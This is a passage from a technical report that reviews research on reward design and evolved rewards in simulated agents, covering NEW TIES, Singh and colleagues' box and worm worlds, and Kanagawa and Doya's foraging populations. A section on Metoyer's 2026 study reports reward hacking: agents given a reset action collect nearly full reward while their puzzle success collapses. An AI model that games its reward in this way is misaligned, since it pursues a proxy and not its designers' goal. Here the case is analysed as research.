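With the energy reward, one mating is enough to teach an agent to do nothing rather than mate when no plant is within reach. The γ term can make a loss worthwhile if it leads to later gains, but children never return energy to their parents, so even an agent with perfect foresight would refuse to mate. The penalty also grows with an agent's energy (one with 90 units would lose only 30 by mating), so the best-fed agents, which could most easily support a child, learn the strongest aversion to having one.

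### Which populations survived

| Setup | Adaptation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Poison drains twice what food provides | Evolution alone | Died out after about 1,000 days |
| Same | Evolution and learning, energy reward only | Lasted longer, but nearly extinct by day 15,000 |
| Same | Evolution and learning, mating reward of 0, 10,000 or 1,000,000 | Survived to the end of the run at day 30,000 |
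| Poison drains as much as food provides | Evolution alone | Survived |
| Same | Evolution and learning | Survived, but learned to choose the right food more slowly |

Griffioen and colleagues conclude that evolution alone was not powerful enough to save the population in the first setup, but the population had almost no time to evolve. The starting agents are up to 365 days old and cannot mate before the age of 1,000 days, so the earliest possible birth is around day 635. The population disappeared at about day 1,000, and most of its founders never reached mating age.

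Learning got the agents through this period, but it didn't teach them what to eat. During the first 1,000 days, edible plants made up about the same share of their meals with learning as without it. The researchers tracked the agents' actions and found that learners often did nothing. This emergent strategy makes sense because an agent that cannot yet tell food from poison loses energy on an average meal and loses less by standing still.

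The survivors then failed to replace themselves. Agents with the energy reward mated about once every 3,000 days, while the average age in the population was about 1,000 days. Because each child has two parents, an agent has to mate twice, on average, to keep the population steady, which would take about 6,000 days at that rate. The agents mated only because they had to try it before they could learn to avoid it, and because they still sometimes acted at random.

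To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the energy reward for mating with a fixed number and left the other rewards unchanged. They tried three values, including zero, and the populations survived with each. Zero is enough because every other action except eating has a negative reward, according to a later account of the same experiments, *Individual, Social and Evolutionary Adaptation in Collective Systems* (Haasdijk, Eiben and Winfield, 2010).

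The zero condition is the most informative of the three because it only removes the penalty for mating, whereas a reward of 1,000,000 could keep a population alive by outweighing everything else the agents learn. The zero condition is therefore good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

Larger mating rewards also made the agents' diet improve faster, even though the rewards had nothing to do with food, probably because they increased the number of matings. The initial decision tree gave learning little chance of discovering the right diet, so most of the improvement had to come from new combinations of inherited trees, and more births produced more of these combinations.

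### How learning hid poor inheritance

Suppose an agent inherits a tree that does not avoid poison. Without learning, it probably starves before it can mate, and its tree disappears. With learning, it may discover that idling saves energy, live long enough to mate, and pass on the tree but not the habit of idling. Learning thus keeps badly adapted agents alive, so selection is less likely to remove their genes. Griffioen and colleagues call this the *hiding effect*.

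They cite work by Giles Mayley, then at the University of Sussex, on the costs and benefits of learning. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, considers an individual that starts with behaviour I and learns a better behaviour J. Its fitness is then

F = f(J) − C(I, J)

where f(J) is the fitness of an individual born with behaviour J, and C(I, J) is the cost of learning it. Individuals that all end up at J differ in fitness only by what they paid to get there. If learning is free, selection cannot tell a well-adapted newborn from a badly adapted one that learns.

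Mayley's model also assumes that evolution can reduce learning when its disadvantages are too great, and that learning and selection work towards the same measure of success. NEW TIES met neither condition. Its agents could not switch learning off, and learning carried no explicit penalty, although a young agent acting at random must sometimes eat poison. More importantly, learning increased an agent's own energy, while selection favoured agents that left descendants. The hiding effect can occur even when learning and selection favour the same behaviour, but agents unlearn reproduction only when the two conflict.

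The second setup, in which evolution alone could sustain a population, tested for hiding. With evolution alone, the agents soon ate almost only edible plants and built up large energy reserves. They improved more slowly and stored less energy when learning was added. Griffioen and colleagues see this as clear evidence of hiding.

Learners also mated much less often, and this difference appeared within the first 5,000 days, before the two groups differed in diet or population size. Fewer births would slow evolution even if learning hid nothing, so this is another possible cause of the slowdown. The researchers suggest that learners were dividing their time between eating and mating to maximise their rewards, but don't state which mating reward these agents had. The results are averages over 10 runs with no measure of variation between them, so it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came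 from hiding and how much from lower birth rates.

With evolution alone, the agents eventually had so much stored energy that they could live without eating, and selection began to favour reproduction instead. Agents evolved that did nothing but mate, and their ability to choose the right food declined.

Learning can also help evolution. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) argues that in a difficult search, trying something once during a lifetime can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a whole new organism, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Hiding also helps when a population can die out, as in the first setup, where selection without learning removed agents so quickly that none were left to evolve. The title of the NEW TIES paper, *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, therefore fits the first setup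 better than the second, where learning held evolution back.

### What the mating reward concedes

The NEW TIES researchers had to specify mating as a useful behaviour, even though the energy reward should have spared them from specifying any. *Emerging Artificial Societies Through Learning* (2006), an earlier report from the project, explains in a note that even a motivation to survive need not be built in, because agents without one are likely to leave no offspring, so evolution will supply it. The same argument ought to apply even more directly to mating, yet two years later the project was giving its agents a built-in reason to mate.

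The argument failed because learning was faster than selection. An agent could learn to avoid mating after a single try, but a new generation took at least 1,000 days, so at most about 15 generations could pass before the population was nearly gone. Selection also had little variation in behavior to act on, because an inherited inclination to mate could at most double the weight of a branch that learning had already ruled out.

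Agents don't stop mating just because reproduction is voluntary and uses energy. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, creatures also choose whether to reproduce, and doing so uses 30 units of energy. No reward trains them during their lives to avoid that loss, so selection preserves the habit of reproducing, as it does in PolyWorld.

The fault in this experiment lies in the choice of reward, so the result may not count against simple rewards in general. The researchers wanted a population that would last, but they rewarded each agent for its own energy, and the agents did what that reward favoured. This is the aim gap described at the start of the report. Haasdijk and colleagues describe the loss as one of group benefits that individual learning did not take into account. However, their three suggested remedies show that a designer still has much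 to decide.

One remedy is the special reward for mating. Even if this reward is set to zero, the designer has to single out mating and exempt it from the energy-based reward.

Another option is to make mating "subconscious", so that learning cannot affect it. Some recent simulations work roughly this way. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), the agents control only two motors, and the program handles births. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) has a similar task with edible and poisonous food, and an evolutionary algorithm breeds each new generation. This protects reproduction, but agents can no longer develop their own strategies for when to have offspring.

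The remaining remedy, and the most direct answer to the objection, is to include benefits to the population in each agent's reward. This is difficult to do. Haasdijk and colleagues point out that an agent can only learn from a quantity it has access to, and no agent in NEW TIES can observe the whole population. Even if every agent received a point for each birth anywhere on the grid, an agent that was idling at the time would get the same point as the parents, and SARSA would credit the idling. A reward that counts the success of an agent's own genes, as in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, avoids some of this problem, but the designer then has to define which agents count as relatives and how much each one counts.

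Griffioen and colleagues also wondered whether there was a best value for the mating reward, high enough to keep the population alive without slowing evolution. They suggested making the value part of the genome so that evolution could find it. Designers would still have to choose to reward mating, but they would no longer have to guess the size of the reward.

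## The box world: a better reward than the measure of success

Singh and colleagues showed in 2010 that a search like the one proposed for the mating reward can also choose the whole reward function. The designer decides how to score a complete life, gives copies of the same learning agent many different reward functions, and keeps the function whose agents score highest. In both experiments, the highest-scoring function rewarded something besides what the score measured.

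Singh and colleagues began by asking why animals do things that bring no obvious reward. In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without food or any other external reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. The researchers think evolution made such activities rewarding in themselves because they helped animals reproduce later. Their search is a simplified version of evolution, without the births and deaths that some other simulations use to evolve reward functions.

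### The optimal reward problem

The *optimal reward problem* is to find the reward function that gives a particular agent the highest average fitness:

r∗ = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

- **A** is the agent, including its learning rule, its memory and all its settings. A(r) is that agent when it learns from the reward function r.
- **R** is the set of reward functions that the designer is willing to try.
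- **M** is one environment, and **P** gives the probability of each environment the agent might face. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from".
- **h** is the complete history of one life, which results when A(r) interacts with M, written ⟨A(r), M⟩.
- **F(h)** is the fitness of that life, and 𝔼 is the average over environments and over the luck within each life.
- **argmax** picks out the reward function with the highest average, and **r∗** is its name.

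The formula describes one search inside another. The designer searches for a reward function that works across all the environments, and each agent spends its life searching for good behaviour in its own environment. If food always comes in boxes but the boxes' locations vary from one environment to another, a good reward function can favour opening boxes, while each agent has to learn where they are.

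The argument that the winner may differ from the fitness-based reward runs as follows:

1. The designer judges a reward function by the average fitness of the agents that learn from it.
2. The set R contains the fitness-based reward.
3. Therefore the best reward function in R does at least as well as the fitness-based reward.
4. A limited agent may fail to find the fittest behaviour when it learns from the fitness-based reward.
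5. If another reward function in R leads that same agent to fitter behaviour, the best one does strictly better.

Step 3 would hold even if every alternative in R were useless, because the highest number on a list can't be lower than any other number on it. Only steps 4 and 5 are substantive, and they depend on the agent and the world. Singh and colleagues write that the optimal reward will "by definition outperform" the fitness-based one in general and never do worse, but the definition guarantees only that it will never do worse.

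An agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward other than the designer's own measure of success. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) lists this as a known result: if the agent can already find the best possible behaviour using that measure as its reward, no other reward can improve on it. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by simply maximising descendants, but that without this understanding, it helps to value intermediate things such as eating.

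### Two boxes on a grid

The first experiment takes place on a 6 by 6 grid. Barriers with gaps divide it into four 3 by 3 rooms. Two of the four corners each hold a box, which gives six possible arrangements, and the boxes stay in place throughout an agent's life. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat, though moves sometimes fail.

A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, at which point the food escapes. The agent therefore has to eat on the next step after opening. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, and once closed it contains food again. The agent is satiated for one step after a meal and hungry the rest of the time.

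Fitness is the number of meals the agent eats in its lifetime. The agent cannot starve and every life has the same length, so a reward for staying alive would have been useless. Singh and colleagues use meals as a substitute for offspring and say they could equally have had the agent procreate instead of eat.

The agent learns by Q-learning, which is the SARSA rule from NEW TIES with γQ(s′, a′) replaced by γ max Q(s′, a′), the discounted estimate for the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. The discount factor is 0.99, all estimates start within 0.001 of zero, and the agent acts at random with a small fixed probability.

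A reward function in this experiment assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and box positions, regardless of where the agent is. Only seven combinations can occur, since the agent opens one box at a time and has always just opened a box when it is satiated. The researchers limited the values for each combination and tried 54,000 reward functions. They tested each one with several learning rates and amounts of random action and kept the best result, so that a good reward function would not rank low because of unsuitable settings.

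They ran the search under two conditions. In the *constant* condition, an agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the *step* condition, it lives for 20,000 steps, and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. Whatever its reward function, an agent can't score in the first half, but it can use the time to learn its way around.

### What the winning reward functions favour

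In both conditions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best fitness-based one. These are their values:

| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, other box open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
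| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A fitness-based reward depends only on whether the agent is satiated or hungry. In the constant condition, the winning reward also gives 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, which rewards the agent for opening boxes before it has eaten anything.

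In the step condition, opening a box earns −0.01 and every other hungry state earns −0.05. Both values are negative, although Singh and colleagues say that the winning rewards give positive reward to activities such as opening boxes, and that this is especially evident in the step condition. But the agent's life is not divided into episodes that it could cut short, so the best behaviour depends on the differences between the rewards. If the designer added 0.05 to every value in that column, opening a box would earn 0.04, every other hungry state would earn 0, and the best policy would stay the same.

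That difference of 0.04 gives the agent a reason to keep opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps. By the time food appears, it has learned the routes and only has to learn to eat. An agent with the fitness-based reward gets −0.01 at every step of the first half whatever it does, so its rewards give it no reason to prefer a box to a bare wall.

### Shuttling and waiting

Agents with the best reward run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stay near one box, wait for it to close, and then open it and eat.

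Shuttling between the boxes produces slightly more food than waiting at one. An agent that waits beside an open box needs about 10 steps for it to close, one to open it and one to eat, or 12 steps per meal. Suppose the other box is 7 steps away (an invented distance). A shuttling agent walks for 7 steps and spends 2 on opening and eating. Sixteen steps have passed since its last visit to that box, so there is about an 81% chance that the box has closed again, and the average wait is about 2 steps. Each meal therefore takes roughly 11 steps.

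A fitness-rewarded agent has trouble discovering this small advantage. With 36 squares and four combinations of open and closed boxes, it can be hungry in 144 different situations, not counting those with a half-open box, and it has six actions to evaluate in each. Once the agent has learned to eat at one box, it must go many steps without food to reach the other, and occasional random moves seldom take it that far. Given enough time, it would probably learn to shuttle between the boxes, since Q-learning eventually finds the best policy under standard conditions. But lives in this experiment are generally too short, and any meals the agent misses while learning lower its fitness.

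The best reward makes the same choice far more obvious. In the constant condition, an agent waiting beside an open box while the other is closed gets −0.05 per step, the worst value in the column. Nine such steps add up to −0.45, while opening the box and eating earns 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so waiting loses reward overall even though the agent gets fed. If it eats while the other box is still open from a recent visit, the meal earns 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9.

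This makes the shuttling less surprising than it first appears. It is an emergent strategy in the sense that the reward function contains no routes or locations, and each agent works those out for itself. However, the reward function comes close to specifying that the agent should use both boxes. A search chose these numbers, but people decided that rewards could depend on the state of the boxes, partly so that the search could find a reward for playing with them. They also experimented with the closing probability and chose it to make shuttling better than waiting. The experiment therefore shows that a better reward can exist, in a world the researchers built to contain one, but not how often that happens.

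### Exploration accounts for part of the gain

Some of the improvement comes from exploration, not from anything specific to boxes. The best fitness-based rewards encourage it by giving a hungry agent a small penalty instead of zero. An agent that stayed hungry forever at −0.005 per step would have a true value of −0.005 / (1 − 0.99) = −0.5, but its estimates start near zero, which is far too optimistic. Each action it tries turns out worse than estimated, so the untried actions look better and it tries those next.

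Singh and colleagues also tested *simple* fitness-based rewards, which give a hungry agent zero. The best reward overall beat these by a large margin, presumably because the simple rewards don't produce this optimism. A designer could have achieved much the same effect by raising the initial estimates without changing the reward. The best fitness-based reward is a fairer comparison, because the search could choose the most useful penalty for it. The best reward overall still did better, which is good evidence that rewarding the agent for opening boxes also helped.

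Rewarding open boxes helps only in the right amount. Under some of the 54,000 reward functions, agents kept both boxes open more of the time than under the winning one, but did not take the time to eat after opening a box. A designer who guessed that opening boxes was useful, and rewarded it too generously, could easily have ended up with one of these reward functions. A standard textbook by Sutton and Barto advises designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved and never how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for people who write rewards by hand. Their own rewards break the rule but work because the search discarded the versions under which the agent ate less.

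### A worm the agent cannot see

The second experiment limits the agent's memory. Its world is a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The agent sees only its own position, whether it is hungry, and whether there is a worm on its square. It doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

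This agent plans: it counts how often each action in each situation has led to each outcome, estimates probabilities from the counts, and always takes the action that looks best. It assumes that an action it has never tried changes nothing.

If the agent's only reward is one point per worm, it gets stuck. After it finds a worm at the end of one corridor, its counts imply that a worm might be there again. It knows of no other way to reach food, so it goes back. But the next worm always appears in a different corridor, and none can appear in this one until the agent has eaten elsewhere. If it has found a worm on one visit out of n, it estimates the chance of finding another there as 1/n, which shrinks but never reaches zero, so it keeps going back.

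The search could combine the point for eating with a reward for doing something the agent had not done recently:

r = β₁ × (1 if satiated, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation, and the search sets the weights β₁ and β₂.

| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
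| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The winner ate nearly seven times as many worms as an agent that moved at random, and about 376 times as many as the fitness-based agent. The second ratio is misleading because the fitness-based agent did much worse than the random one, so the first is a better measure of the value of systematic exploration.

Eating contributes very little to the total under the winning reward function. At 408.7 worms per life, the agent eats about once every 24 steps. If it last took each of its actions 20 steps earlier (an invented figure), the novelty term would give it about 0.94 per step, or roughly 23 points between one worm and the next. The worm itself adds 0.147. Someone who saw this reward function without knowing its history would conclude that the designer wanted an agent that keeps varying its actions, and might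 never guess that the purpose was to collect food. The small reward for eating is still needed, because without it the agent would be rewarded for eating a worm only when it had not done so lately, as with any other action.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates *extrinsic* rewards, such as those for food, from *intrinsic* ones, such as those for play or curiosity. Both spread because they raise fitness, but they differ in how directly they do so. Even eating and sex only predict reproductive success. On this view, a reward for energy and a reward for opening boxes are both proxies in any world where fitness means offspring, though the reward for energy is the closer one.

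### Rewards that compensate for an agent's limits

If the best reward depends on the agent's limits, changing those limits should change how much the reward helps. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They let the agent see the worm at all times but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. From the farthest square, it needed to look 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched again for the best mix of rewards for eating and novelty.

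At planning depth 0, the agent acts at random whatever its reward, so searching for a better reward could not help. At depth 8 and above, one point per worm was already optimal. At the depths in between, the extra reward helped a great deal, and at some of them it helped at least as much as two more steps of planning. This is the clearest evidence for step 4 of the argument, because only the planning limit varied, while the agent, the world and the choice of rewards stayed the same.

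Other experiments in the paper gave the agent an inaccurate model of its world. In one, the shortest route led through a dark room of two squares that the agent could not tell apart. When rewarded with one point per worm, the agent kept entering the room expecting to come out on the other side, but left on the side it had entered. In another, a fan blew the agent away from the worm, and the agent kept trying to push past it. The search could now also reward or penalise situations that the agent predicted badly. It selected a penalty, which made the agent take the longer route.

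| Limit | Worms per step, one point per worm | Worms per step, best reward found | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm hidden, no memory of past visits | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the first row, the comparison agent keeps track of where the worm could be. The agent without memory reached about 65% of the comparison agent's rate, so a good reward only partly substitutes for memory. In the other two rows, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the troublesome squares, and the agent using the reward found by search came very close to matching it.

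The rewards also worked in each other's worlds. An agent with the reward found for the dark room ate 0.0782 worms per step in the world with the fan, and a version of that reward with rounded numbers did well in both worlds. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration, and the two worlds are similar, since the solution in both is to take a detour.

They had designed all these worlds themselves, so they also tested a standard problem called Acrobot, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The usual reward is −1 per step. The agent learned faster with a reward of about −0.1 plus the height of the tip, except when its representation of the arm was at the coarsest level of detail.

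Some additions to a reward, called *shaping rewards*, are guaranteed not to change which policy is best. They have the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates, so their influence fades as it learns. This makes them a safe choice when the fitness-based reward leads to the right behaviour but does so slowly. They would not be enough for the agent without memory, which needs to explore for its entire life. A novelty reward tuned for that agent is a stronger remedy, but unlike a shaping reward, it would continue to influence behaviour if the designer later gave the agent a better memory. With weights of 0.147 and 0.989, the improved agent would probably still spend most of its effort on novelty, even though it could now find food directly. Designers therefore need to revise a reward that compensates for an agent's limit when that limit changes.

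### What the search needs

Searching the box world's 54,000 reward functions would take 108 billion steps if each were tested for 200 lives of 10,000 steps, at only one setting of the agent. A single agent with the ordinary fitness-based reward would almost certainly learn to shuttle in that time. The search is worthwhile only if many agents then use the result, or if the agents face new arrangements of boxes and have little time to learn each one.

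Bratman and colleagues ask whether a better reward still helps when the agent must use its own computing time to find it. They compare an agent that divides its time between choosing a reward function and planning with it to an agent that only plans. On a small foraging grid, the agent that divided its time did better when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning alone worked better. In the board game Othello, the agent that divided its time needed up to nearly twice the computing time to plan to the same depth, but it still played better than the ordinary agent when both had equal time. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) also search for a better reward during the agent's lifetime, adjusting it based on the agent's experience.

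Even a more efficient search has to measure fitness. In the box world, a program does this by counting meals. But if a designer wants a robot to be useful around a house for ten years, nobody can run 54,000 ten-year trials, so the search has to use a shorter test, which is also a proxy. The search will then find whichever reward function produces the highest score on that test, even if it does so in ways the designer would reject. A search can therefore reduce the reward gap but not the aim gap, because it takes F as given.

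### Later work on learned rewards

Researchers still use this two-level arrangement. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the early work by Sorg and others with later methods in which one level of optimisation sets the reward and another learns from it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses almost the same formula as Singh and colleagues to state the problem, but it measures fitness after training. In the box world, fitness also reflected the meals an agent missed while learning.

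The largest change is in the set R. Singh and colleagues chose among numbers for seven situations, while recent systems have a language model write the reward function as code. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eureka, which reads a simulated environment's code and a task description, writes a reward function, and revises it using a summary of how training went. Its rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. That supports the claim that people's first choice of reward is often not the best one, although an expert's reward isn't necessarily the fitness-based reward.

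A reward found by search might also work only on the problems used to select it. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains a model to propose better reward functions and scores the model by results on one set of problems. Performance on separate test problems rose along with that score, which gives some reassurance that the rewards also work on new problems similar to the old ones.

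*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) puts rewards found by search to a harder test, following a plan published before the search began. Its agents learn small puzzles with keys and doors. Each candidate reward function gives the agent four artificial needs, which it relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, putting something down, or opening or closing a door. Twelve numbers set how much each need counts, how far one event relieves it, and how fast it returns. The winning function rewards the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door in each episode, much as the winning function in the box world rewarded opening boxes.

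On a puzzle that wasn't used in the search, agents with this reward succeeded in 46% of attempts on average during training, compared with 0.4% for agents rewarded only for completing the puzzle and 6% for agents with an added novelty reward. But only 4 of the 20 runs with the searched reward learned to solve the puzzle reliably. A reward that Metoyer had designed by hand, which specified the door and object that mattered, succeeded in all 20 runs. On one of the puzzles used in the search, the hand-designed reward had no such hints and did much worse than the searched one.

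Metoyer's results also illustrate how luck can inflate the best scores in a search. The best three candidates from his more sophisticated search method all scored lower when he retested them with new random starts, by 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. A plausible explanation, which he did not test, is that picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky candidates. Averaging over 200 environments in the box world leaves less room for luck, but the best of 54,000 reward functions had many more chances to benefit from it than the best of the few fitness-based ones.

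Metoyer then trained new agents with the winning reward and one extra action, which reset all four needs to zero with no penalty. Average success on a puzzle that earlier agents had learned well fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% for agents rewarded only for completing the puzzle. Yet the new agents collected slightly more of the winning reward than the earlier ones, about 0.637 per episode out of a possible 0.640. The search had not included a reset action, so it had not penalized reward functions that were vulnerable to one. Metoyer recommends including such shortcuts in the search environments, though this only protects against shortcuts the designer has already thought of.

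## Simulations in which the reward function evolves

In the box world, a program scored agents' complete lives by counting meals and kept the reward function with the best score. In other simulations, which use no such score, agents inherit a reward function from a parent, learn from it throughout their lives, and die or reproduce depending on their energy. A reward function spreads if the agents that learn from it leave more offspring.

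Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One chose actions, and the other rated how well things were going. These ratings were used to train the first network. Populations that combined learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more successfully than populations with only one of the two.

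Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the judging network's task was fairly easy. Its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents died and which reproduced. They also explain that agents must inherit some judge of this kind, because an agent that learned how to judge its actions would need a second judge to guide that learning, and so on without end.

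### An energy budget with births and deaths

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simplify the inherited judge to two numbers, which makes its evolution easy to follow. Their agents are discs on a walled plane, each with two motors and a set of sensors facing forwards. An agent eats a piece of food by touching it with its front. At every step, its energy e changes as follows:

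new e = e + n − 0.00002 × |a| − 0.001

Here n is the number of food items eaten in that step, and |a| is the combined size of the two motor forces and can reach about 113. An agent at rest can live on one food item every 1,000 steps, while an agent pushing forwards at full force needs one about every 300 steps.

Hunger and age both raise the risk of death. The chance of dying in a given step, at age t and energy e, is

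h(t, e) = k₁ / (1 + k₂ exp(k₃e)) + k₄ exp(k₅t)

where k₁ to k₅ are positive constants. The first term is the risk from hunger, which shrinks towards zero as energy rises. The second is the risk from ageing, which doubles about every 173,000 steps, so that hardly any agent lives much beyond a million steps however well it eats.

The chance of having a child in a given step rises with energy and then levels off:

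b(e) = k₆ / (1 + exp(−k₇e))

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would make starving agents the most fertile, but according to its text and its description of the graph, births increase with energy. A parent gives 40% of its energy to the child. Births happen automatically, so agents cannot learn to avoid them, as agents in NEW TIES did. The reward function does not count the energy that a parent gives away.

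The reward at each step is a weighted sum of food eaten and motor effort:

r = (food weight) × n + 0.01 × (effort weight) × |a|

Only the two weights evolve, and they start close to zero. Each child copies its parent's weights with random changes, usually small but occasionally large, and the program keeps both weights between −10 and 10. An agent's weights stay fixed for life. Its policy is a neural network that starts random and improves by reinforcement learning. Children don't inherit what their parents learned.

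Kanagawa and Doya let the reward weights evolve but tuned the world so that populations would last. With the energy settings they chose, none of ten trial populations died out in about the first million steps. When effort used 50% more energy, five of the ten died out, and when it used twice as much, all ten did. The rewards therefore evolved in a world where effort takes fairly little energy.

### A liking for effort

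The main experiment ran five populations for about 10 million steps each, or 300 to 400 generations. The food weight became positive in all five, and most agents born towards the end had a food weight above 4. These positive weights evolved through births and deaths alone, without anyone specifying that food was good.

The effort weight ended slightly negative in three populations, as one would expect, since effort uses energy. In the other two it became largely positive, so those agents received a reward for spending energy.

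This reward for effort can easily outweigh the reward for food. As the formula is written, an agent with equal weights on food and effort gets slightly more reward from one step at full force than from a meal. Even if full force counted as only 1, as it does in Kanagawa and Doya's later work, 100 steps at full force would match a meal, and the average agent ate only about once every 1,000 steps. In both cases, such an agent gets most of its return from moving around.

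Kanagawa and Doya guess that the reward for effort helps newborns explore. A newborn has never eaten, so it has had no food reward to learn from. A reward for effort encourages it to move from its first step, which brings it into contact with food. The same reward can be a disadvantage later, when the agent knows how to forage and would do better to save energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a more realistic simulation would let rewards change between childhood and adulthood.

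Another possibility is that selection hardly acted on the effort weight and random mutation increased it. When Kanagawa and Doya let the weights change at random, without selection, the weights eventually spread into all four corners of the range, including the two where effort has a large negative weight. None of the five evolved populations ended in those two corners, presumably because an agent that strongly dislikes moving starves. Selection therefore seems to have prevented a strong dislike of effort but done little to limit a liking for it.

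### Scarcer food, moving food and poison

Kanagawa and Doya also varied the size of the plane and the places where food appeared, and kept the food supply the same.

| World | Food eaten per agent per step | Food weight | Effort weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.001 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Largely positive in 2 runs, slightly negative in 3 |
| Larger plane | 0.0008 | Positive | Either sign, slightly lower than baseline |
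| Smaller plane | 0.0045 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear tendency |
| Food clustered in the centre | 0.0039 | Hardly evolved | Hardly evolved |
| Food cluster that moves between corners | 0.00096 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative in all 5 runs |

In the two easy worlds, agents ate about four times as much as in the baseline, and their reward weights barely evolved. When almost any agent can feed itself, a good reward function gives little advantage. On the larger plane, where food was sparser, effort weights were slightly lower. That fits the idea that saving energy matters more when food is scarce, but agents there still found effort rewarding.

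The moving cluster of food shifted to the next corner each time the population had eaten 1,000 items, so agents had to keep finding food again. The effort weight turned mostly negative in every run, even though the need to explore might be expected to favour a liking for effort. Kanagawa and Doya argue that random wandering works well when food is spread evenly but not when it is bunched together, so the agents had to rely more on learning, and that this favoured rewards that save energy.

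That narrows the original explanation without refuting it. A reward for effort may help newborns mainly where nearly every path leads to food. The program also places each child near its parent, and parents probably gather near the cluster, so newborns in this world may have had less exploring to do. Five runs per world is also very few. If the location of food made no difference and two of the ten runs evolved a reward for effort, both would fall in the baseline group 22% of the time. Rewarding effort only during the first part of life would test the explanation more directly.

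In two further experiments, the agents could also evolve a separate weight for a second kind of food, which they could tell apart from the first by sight. This *poor* food gave 0.2 units of energy instead of 1. The weight for normal food was always strongly positive, but the weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive, even though agents gained energy by eating it. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a dislike of poor food helps agents to concentrate on the better kind. Agents also had little energy to gain from poor food. The world held up to 90 normal items and 30 poor ones, so at full stock the poor food contained only about 6% of the energy.

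Poisonous food took energy away, but most populations evolved a positive reward for eating it. There were up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones. An agent that ate both kinds in that proportion would gain 3 units from three normal items and lose 0.4 or 0.6 from one poisonous item (the paper gives both figures), so the poison would cancel between 13% and 20% of the energy gained from normal food. This loss is substantial but survivable. The benefit of a taste for poison is less clear, and with few runs, chance may explain why the weight was more often positive than negative. The effort weight also drifted in different directions in both experiments, which makes it more plausible that chance played a part in the baseline split.

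### Fear, company and pitfalls

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya added predators and let agents evolve rewards for what they see. Prey eat plants. Predators eat prey by touching them with their mouths, and gain 60% of the energy the prey had stored. Both species evolve four weights:

r = (eating weight) × n + 0.01 × (effort weight) × (effort) + 0.1 × (prey weight) × (closeness of nearest prey) + 0.1 × (predator weight) × (closeness of nearest predator)

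Effort and closeness range from 0 to 1. In this simulation, "fear" means that a prey agent has a negative predator weight. For example, an agent with a predator weight of −20 loses 1 point at every step in which its closeness reading for a predator is 0.5. A positive prey weight rewards a prey agent for being near other prey.

Each run began with 150 prey and 10 predators and lasted about 10 million steps, or roughly 500 generations of prey and 50 of predators. In five runs under the standard conditions, eating weights became clearly positive in both species. The prey's effort weight was positive in every run, so prey again evolved to find effort rewarding, and more consistently than before. The predators' effort weight was positive in some runs and negative in others.

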